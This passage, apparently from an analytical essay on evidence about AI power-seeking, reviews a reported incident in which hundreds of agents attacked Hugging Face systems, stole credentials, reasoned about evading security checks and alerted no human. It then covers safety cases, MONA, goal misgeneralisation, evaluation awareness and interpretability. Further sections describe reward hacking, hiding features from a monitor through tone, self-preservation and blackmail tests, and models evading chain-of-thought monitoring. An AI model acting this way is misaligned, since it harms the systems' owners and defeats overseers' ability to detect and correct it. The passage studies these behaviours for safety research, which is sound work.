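The score does not explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments to give others useful results, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. Two thirds of the classified agents showed a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent that collects access because somebody might use it later is closer to Bostrom's picture of instrumental convergence than one that looks up an answer. But an agent could do all of this without having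 power as a final goal. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain why they treated one another's requests as instructions, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

All these findings warrant caution. The investigators did not check the classifications of motive carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, so Carlsmith would call its work untrusted labour. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

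### The agents that did not take part

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack. Some of the others had little or no chance to join, because they had finished before it began or arrived as it was ending. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined quickly, so at most 53 stayed out. Some of those that joined may have taken part only briefly.

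The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board are even weaker evidence of disposition. Most took no part in the attack because they never had the opportunity, like the assistant on its sealed machine. The share that took part could be a few per cent, 58% or more than 90%, depending on which group one counts. Only the last figure comes close to measuring what this policy did when it had the opportunity.

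Of the agents that held back, the clearest example noticed another agent's activity, judged it malicious and decided to keep away. Others refused only in part. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so the one that refused had the same weights as hundreds that attacked. These cases therefore do not show that some agents had milder policies than others. The refusal shows that the policy could recognise the objection and sometimes act on it. The veto suggests that the policy had a stronger inhibition against deceiving a person than any it had against breaking into a computer. This fits Carlsmith's description of an agent whose restraint depends on how it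 would gain power.

The 533 agents are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages, gave each other assignments and sometimes cited each other's participation as a reason to join. An agent that met the same opportunity alone might have behaved better, or might never have got so far. None of the 533 alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

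The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. This is the question of whether the disposition claim is true, and the terms of this investigation excluded it. Nobody can infer the answer from the incident alone. The agents stopped short of some harmful acts, but Hugging Face cut off their access, and many had already stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine.

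The UK AI Security Institute has results from a smaller set of real opportunities, 122 test runs with access to the live internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. Runs are a better unit than actions here, because a model that has overstepped once may continue from there. Ten in 122 is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5% to 14%. In the other 112 runs, the model may have refused to take an unsanctioned action, had no use for one, or not thought of one.

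These counts do not show why the models acted, and a model's own explanation may not either, as AISI found when it reconstructed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Containment and disposition in a safety case

Developers have begun to justify their confidence in a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case makes it easier to separate the claim that an AI has limited opportunity to seek power from the claim that it would not seek power, because each premise needs its own evidence.

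OpenAI's plans after the incident cover containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Its public statements contain premises of several kinds:

| Premise | What it concerns | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents cannot reach systems outside their environment | Containment | Stronger isolation, several independent controls, repeated attack tests |
| Monitoring would catch a dangerous action in time | Containment, with some dependence on the policy | The reviewing model would have flagged most dangerous actions in the attack records tested |
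| With production instructions and tools, the model rarely compromises outside systems | Disposition, over a narrow range of situations | A more than hundredfold drop in preliminary experiments |
| A larger training run will produce a model that behaves acceptably | Disposition of a policy that does not exist yet | Smaller training runs and evaluations |

The first premise has the most familiar kind of support. OpenAI describes its security measures as ones that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", and engineers can test these measures by attacking them, without knowing a model's goals. The weak point is the assumption that the barriers are independent. Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 times only if neither failure makes the other more likely. But an agent that gets past one barrier may gain the means to defeat the next.

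The monitoring premise rests on tests of an attack whose outcome was already known. OpenAI had its reviewing model examine records from the incident, but the agents had not faced that reviewer at the time. They had often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, and a policy that does this might act differently once it knows about the reviewer. The support for the premise therefore depends partly on the policy.

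The hundredfold drop is the most direct evidence about disposition in OpenAI's account. It shows that instructions and tools can greatly change how often a model oversteps. It supports a disposition claim whose range *S* contains only production conditions, but not a claim about the same model with different instructions. Even at a much lower rate, the model can still fail often if the company runs it enough.

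OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may be rare, but its parts are common. More than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved, and customers will also ask for things that cannot be done. OpenAI also wants its models to be persistent.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because developers found no fault in it at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. This criticism applies most strongly to disposition premises, which often consist of little more than a clean record. It is hard to act on, because nobody understands why a trained model refuses as well as engineers understand why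 a turbine blade holds. But Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case has to be kept up throughout a system's life, since a case written for one set of permissions does not cover the next.

The last premise in the table extends stepwise widening from permissions to models. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned training run while smaller ones provided "more evidence of alignment". This is more cautious than starting the large run at once. But the argument for widening permissions assumed that the same policy would be running at the next level, whereas each training run produces a new policy. The larger model might be more persistent than the smaller ones, and persistence separated OpenAI's long-running model from predecessors that had stopped at the same kind of barrier.

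## Evidence from how the policy was trained

A developer can examine how a policy is trained even before there is a policy to test. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The company might argue that its assistant's training never rewarded gaining unauthorised power, that training produces policies that pursue only what it rewarded, and that the assistant's work will resemble its training. If all three claims are true, the assistant would not seek power.

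### What the objective rewarded

An objective can reward gaining power without mentioning it. Suppose the company trains its assistant on projects that run from Monday to Friday and rewards only the quality of Friday's report. If renting an unauthorised server on Monday improves the report, RL will make the assistant more likely to rent one. The company therefore has to check whether gaining resources would have raised the reward, not just whether the reward function mentions them.

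Training the assistant on a sealed machine would ensure that servers never raised the reward. But the training would then have the same gap as the year of logs, because the assistant would never have had a server within reach. Some researchers have instead proposed designs that leave the opportunity in place and change what the policy gets credit for.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the period over which training counts rewards. In state *s*, ordinary RL favours the action *a* with the highest value of

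r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. Monday's action then earns Monday's reward and the overseer's approval, regardless of how Friday's report turns out. If the overseer sees no merit in renting a server, renting one earns nothing, even if it would have improved the report.

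Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent under ordinary RL has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has this incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the two that used a language model. In one of these two, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its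 input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate tests.

In the other, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary RL scored above this limit, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more favourably and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality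 hardly affected its score.

The third environment comes closest to power-seeking, because the agent can disable a camera that monitors it. On a small grid, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases, and MONA agents in none. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always cheated, and under MONA it stopped cheating. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards, and not only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

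The result depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from the summary, and the model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. If the overseer waits for the final result before approving anything, the method becomes ordinary RL.

Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer with classifiers trained on sample runs. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Training was also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. As with the sealed assistant's logs, the absence of cheating may therefore reflect a lack of ability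 or opportunity.

Agents trained with MONA will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to recognize. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers. If the assistant can rent a server with one command, MONA discourages this only if the overseer disapproves of that command.

### Credit for some effects and not others

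*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective change. The designer names a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, such as a user's political opinions. Training then scores each action as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The agent gets credit for its other effects but none for what it achieves by changing the protected part.

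In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

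If the person falls into the river for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short path. The researchers consider this desirable because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. This is less clearly desirable for power-seeking. A company could protect the assistant's permissions in this way so that the assistant has no incentive to obtain new ones. But if an employee left an administrator's account open by mistake, the objective might still reward the assistant for using it.

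The method also does not prevent side effects. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Training also requires an estimate of what the protected part would have done by default, and over several steps, experiments cannot provide that estimate without further assumptions.

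A more radical proposal is to build a system that does not pursue any goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) sets out a research plan for a "Scientist AI", which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely different answers to questions are. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do.

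A predictor can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes the result, and a system that gained from accurate forecasts might learn to make its own come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. They would also ask some questions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect. This resembles the path-specific approach because it removes credit for success that comes from influencing the outcome.

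Bengio and colleagues argue that their objective has a single best solution and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. If so, the plan avoids a problem with rewarding agents for results, which is that stronger optimisation makes it easier to find ways to cheat. But a real system would only approximate the best solution, and they treat the possibility that it could develop goals as a risk that needs separate safeguards.

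Even if one of these designs worked perfectly, the company would have shown only what the training rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes RL's incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that the policy won't. The policy might find a way to cheat by luck, or might already have a character that inclines it to cheat.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though they rewarded the right thing in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains early demonstrations, including the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

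Another of their experiments is more relevant to power. An agent in a maze collected keys, which it needed to open chests, and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were now useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

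Keys were a resource in this maze, and the agent was never directly rewarded for collecting them. It kept collecting them anyway, probably because doing so had always led to reward. This shows that a trained policy can pursue things that training did not directly reward. An assistant that often needed more computing time in training might likewise keep acquiring it after its work no longer required it. However, the agent was allowed to take the keys, so the experiment does not show that an agent would break a rule to get them.

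More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the intended goal by continuing to learn on the altered levels without any reward. Both remedies require situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. A company can easily add mazes with spare keys, but it can't safely add real chances to take over a bank.

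Training data can also fit two goals equally well, in which case other features of the training process determine which one the policy learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, with rewards that did not favour colour over shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### How many of the possible goals favour power

If training leaves several goals possible, it matters how many of them would lead to power-seeking. In their theorem, Turner and colleagues counted goals without regard to training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies a similar argument to the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal for which the policy's behaviour in training was optimal. It uses a more general result from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers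 Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) that also covers agents that do not choose optimally.

Suppose the agent enters a situation unlike any in training and can either shut down or carry on. Shutdown is an end state whose reward it collects once. If it carries on, it can reach any of *n* states that it can keep revisiting. Suppose also that it values later rewards enough to prefer revisiting one of these states over shutting down when both give the same reward per visit.

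Any goal in the set that favours shutdown must give it a higher reward than each of the *n* states, because otherwise the agent would do better to visit one of them repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states produces a new goal that favours avoiding shutdown. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent never visited either state in training. Since the swap works with any of the *n* states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 3/4 if *n* is 3.

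The agent's time horizon affects which states count. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a rate of 0.5, only states one step away count. The argument therefore covers fewer states when a policy has short-sighted goals, though training on short-term rewards does not ensure that the policy's own goals will be short-sighted.

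Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot return to any state it visited in training. Whether the last assumption holds for the newly networked assistant depends on how one describes its states. The assistant can open the same spreadsheets as before, but a spreadsheet on a networked machine may count as a new state.

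The random draw is the most doubtful assumption. The agents that preferred yellow things to lines did so consistently, and Langosco and colleagues found that their results held across several training runs. Real training seems to favour some compatible goals over others. Power-seeking could be less likely than the theorem suggests if training favours modest goals, or more likely if it favours goals like collecting every key. Tarsney argues that results with such strong assumptions give only limited support to instrumental convergence as a general thesis. These results still undermine the company's argument, because they show how a policy could fit its training perfectly and later resist shutdown.

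### Training a policy not to seek power

A developer can actively train against power-seeking. Carlsmith considers the objection that this may not be very hard, and that evolution did not try to do it with humans. The company could give its assistant thousands of simulated chances to rent servers and penalise it each time it did so without permission. This training would be better evidence than never having rewarded power, because it rules out every policy that would have kept renting servers without permission despite the penalties.

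The remaining candidates include policies that avoid seeking power only because they expect to be penalised for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned policy might behave well only while it expected supervisors to penalise it. Training would reward its good behaviour and so reinforce the goals behind it, and the policy might seek power openly once it noticed that training had ended. The argument assumes that the policy already has far-reaching goals and understands its situation. It explains how such goals might survive penalties, but not how often training produces a policy that has them.

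The penalty in the loan experiment failed in a simpler way, because the model avoided it by not mentioning nationality while its decisions still depended on nationality. The penalty does not seem to have taught the model this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left nationality out of its summaries and signalled it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that it was already inclined not to mention nationality. The low penalties showed that the summaries satisfied the monitor, but they were no evidence that the model had stopped using nationality.

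Developers can also repeat a training procedure to see what it tends to produce. Suppose a company trains 20 small models with the same procedure but different random starting points, and none seeks power when it has a safe opportunity. If more than about 14% of such models would seek power, the chance of seeing none do so in 20 runs would be less than 5%. This is useful evidence about the procedure that doesn't depend on guessing which goals are most natural. But it covers only the opportunities in the tests, and a much larger model might learn something different from the same procedure.

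### When the work stops resembling the training

Even if the assistant learned exactly what the company intended for its training tasks, its later work may differ from those tasks. Running it for longer can be enough to cause problems. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed monsters on contact.

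One version of the agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were valuable. Shah and colleagues then let it run for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself, by surviving long enough to remove the reason for shields. Its rules and tools had not changed. An assistant that runs for longer could do the same. If it trained on short tasks in which a little spare computing time was always useful, then during a month-long project it might already have plenty and still ask for more, or take it.

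An agent that continues to learn can also do damage before further training corrects its behavior. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in an environment where it earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, it never recovered. Further training is therefore a poor safeguard against an irreversible first mistake.

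Further training can also make the original objective irrelevant. If the company trains its assistant with MONA and then improves it with ordinary RL on the results of week-long projects, the later stage may reward the strategies that MONA was meant to exclude. MONA could remove a habit of blocking the camera, and ordinary RL can presumably create that habit in a policy that lacks it. A claim about the training has to cover every stage, including any that another company carries out after buying the model.

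New tools can weaken MONA's protection even if the weights never change. MONA protects against plans that need more steps than training takes into account. In the camera experiments, agents became more likely to cheat as training took more steps into account, but it could safely include more steps when blocking the camera required more boxes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm in it. A tool that opens an account, rents a server and installs a program with one command turns several steps into one. If the company adds such a tool after training, the overseer has never judged its use, and if it adds the tool before training, the overseer has to recognise the danger in a single action.

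Bengio and colleagues' predictor could change in a similar way. Someone might repeatedly ask it which action would most probably raise a company's profits and have a simple program carry out each answer. The predictor would still have no goal, but it and the program would together form an agent that pursues profit. For many companies, more computing power, money and influence would raise the agent's chance of success.

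## Evidence from inside the model

In the two-room world, the mild agent and the acquisitive agent both stay at the desk while the door is locked, so we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. But they differ internally, because only the acquisitive agent values an hour in the back room at 3 points. Suppose investigators had an instrument that detected this value in 90% of acquisitive agents and wrongly reported it in 10% of mild ones. Without anyone opening the door, a negative reading would lower the probability that an agent is acquisitive from 10% to about 1.2%. Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only what an evaluator can learn from behaviour.

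No such instrument exists for the company's assistant. To support the disposition claim with internal evidence, the company would have to show that:

1. It has identified the process in the model that makes the assistant leave unauthorised servers alone.
2. This process takes account of what a server would be worth, so the restraint is not just a failure to notice.
3. The same process would operate, and give the same answer, throughout *S*.

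The third premise is still a generalisation, since investigators can examine the model only in situations they can create. But if they know the process, they can tell which changes of situation matter. If the assistant holds back because it has registered that a filter will block the order, it may stop holding back when the company removes the filter, whereas removing the filter should make no difference if it holds back because of the rule.

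Signs that the model represents the benefit of a server would not show that it is dangerous, because an assistant would also need to understand that benefit to have a reason to ask for permission. To judge the danger, researchers would need to find out how this understanding affects the model's choice.

### Three routes to transparency

Trained models are opaque, and Carlsmith describes three ways to deal with this. *Interpretability* means making the model itself easier to understand. *Open agency* leaves the models opaque but combines them into an agent whose plans people can read. A *new paradigm* would replace machine learning with systems that people understand from the start, the way a programmer understands a program she wrote.

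Carlsmith calls the new paradigm by far the most speculative of these, because no alternative is nearly as powerful as machine learning. He suggests that developers might not need one until they build superintelligence, and that earlier AI systems could help find one.

He thinks it may be too hard in practice to use interpretability to understand a model so thoroughly that nothing important is missing. He also thinks it may be limited in principle, because a superhuman system might use concepts people cannot grasp, and some of what a model computes might have no explanation much simpler than the computation itself. He still expects interpretability to be useful, and it has produced most of the experiments so far.

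### Finding a representation and showing what it does

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched these for signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations:

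v = average over the pairs of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

The list *v* acts as a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it. The higher the score, the more the prompt resembles real use. In all six models studied, at the best layer, a real conversation scored higher than a test question more than 70% of the time, where 50% is chance.

The models therefore contain the information, but they may not use it. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the models' answers from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. In most of the models, the internal score predicted these ratings no better than a random direction did.

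The researchers then added the direction to a model's activations while it was writing, a technique called *steering*. This raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Adding the direction can therefore make models talk about being tested, but the direction explains little about when they normally do so.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that power-seeking was among the behaviours that steering increased most compared with prompting. The company could probably find a direction that makes its assistant seek power, but this would show only that the model can behave this way.

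A direction's label can also be misleading. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and, separately, with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both interventions raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Testing only the scheming features might have led an investigator to conclude that scheming caused the increase.

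Altering a representation that the model is already using is more informative. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of an activation from before the second line suggested that the model was planning to end that line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the new rhyme replaced the old one in about half of the attempts.

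This is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers predicted a specific change from what they had read in the model. To test the assistant in the same way, researchers would find the point where it represents that a server would speed up its work, remove that information, and check whether the assistant still considers renting one.

Showing that no representation of this kind exists is much harder, because a negative result covers only the layers investigators examined and the forms of information their method can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be in a form that a model cannot put into words. Their method also often produces false claims about the text a model has just read, and further training did not reduce the rate. The researchers place more trust in broad themes that recur at several points in the text.

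### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one run of an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. It declined and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

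Researchers have therefore tried suppressing evaluation awareness inside a model and repeating the test. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when Anthropic's researchers did this. The effect on Opus 4.6 was smaller. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Cooperation with misuse also increased in Claude Mythos Preview, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

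The Mythos Preview result is the most relevant to the disposition claim, and it is mildly reassuring. If the model had avoided seeking power mainly because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have made a larger difference. This assumes that the suppression worked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to produce a marker when it seems to be in an evaluation. Telling this model it was not being evaluated brought the marker's rate close to zero, but steering with directions worked less well. A model may therefore still recognise a test after researchers try to suppress its awareness.

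An increase in bad behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, the model would do this in ordinary use too, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is. Steering can also affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview toward positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering it toward negative ones reduced them. Researchers therefore need to compare suppression with equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

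It can also help to steer a model both toward and away from evaluation awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation rate nearly unchanged. Inducing awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the rate of words indicating awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. This suggests that the model shows less self-preservation when it suspects a test, but that it rarely suspected one in the original experiment. With the suppression result alone, readers might have concluded that awareness had no effect on this model.

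Even if researchers could completely suppress a model's recognition that a test is simulated, this would only make the simulated opportunity to seek power seem real to the model. It would not show what the model would do with a much larger opportunity.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Investigators can test their methods on models deliberately given a hidden objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the *reward model*, the system that grades answers during training, and to hide that objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*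 that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the hidden objective.

This task resembles the company's problem because both require finding the reason for a behaviour as well as noticing it. A model might add chocolate to an omelette for many reasons, and the auditors had to find the one that also explained its other behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the exercise on a version of this model, using AI agents as auditors. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes found the root cause without seeing any of its training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read in the descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many separate features, did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but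 none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not what connected them. Auditors who had examined only the later layer might have wrongly concluded that the biases had no common objective.

Even the successful audits did not establish a motive. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew its habits were documented flaws in reward models, but it did not have to show that this knowledge caused the habits. The describing model had also started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have inferred some of what it wrote from its own knowledge of the invented study.

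*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. None of the behaviours involved acquiring resources without permission. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

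Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points for models that had undergone the more effective training against confession.

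Internal tools can lower an investigator's success rate because they provide more evidence to misread. For example, steering models toward honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. But internal tools sometimes helped a lot. For one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the investigator's success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although the investigator succeeded 15 times in 16 with the best tool based on conversation alone.

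At these rates, one clean audit might be only weak evidence that a model would not seek power. Suppose an audit would find a hidden disposition to seek power 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm. A clean result would lower the company's estimate of the chance that the model has this disposition from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit succeeded only 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest group of models, the estimate would fall to about 8%. *AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every model had something to find and every run ended in guesses.

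The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a behaviour trained narrowly into a model may leave clearer traces than a disposition that develops gradually over long training.

### Agents whose plans people can read

Open agency, Drexler's proposal to divide work among components, can limit what each component is able to do. Carlsmith is interested in another benefit, the evidence people can get by reading what the components write to each other. He compares the system to a corporation. The human brains that make up a corporation are opaque, but an outsider could learn a great deal about its plans from its memos if they accurately recorded what drove its decisions.

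Suppose the company splits its assistant into a planner and an executor, and the executor sees only the written plan. If the plan includes renting a server, the company can find out before the executor acts. It can also change the plan and check that the executor's actions change to match, which is evidence that the plan controls what the assistant does. A barrier that only blocked the rental would reveal much less about what the assistant was trying to do.

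A readable plan may not show why the planner chose it. For example, a planner might choose a sensible way to finish a report that also leaves it with access to a useful account, and the plan might not show whether that access was the reason for the choice. Carlsmith notes that components capable of planning might seek power themselves, and that several of them might coordinate through hidden signals, through a shared memory, or just by predicting what the others will do.

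He suggests using components too weak to plan in this way, or closing the hidden channels, for instance by having another system paraphrase every message. Weak components would make the evidence about plans more reliable but the agent somewhat less capable. Closing the channels helps show that the text people read is what passes between the components, but it does not reveal a motive that a component never needs to communicate. Readable plans can therefore support a claim about what the whole agent will do in this architecture. They are weaker evidence about what the planner would do if the company copied it to a machine where it did not have to write its plans down.

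Carlsmith also expects open agency to be less efficient. Developers might reach the same level of ability with fewer resources by letting components share a memory that people cannot read and by training the whole system together.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The most common form of open agency today is monitoring a model's chain of thought. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

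GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and is better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

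The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not whether it is inclined to. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, a model whose written reasoning was less incriminating would receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Flags based only on the model's actions would not have this problem.

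A chain of thought that describes a plan to steal credentials is still strong evidence against a model. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence in the model's favour than it used to be, because a model that can misbehave without writing about it can produce the same text. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

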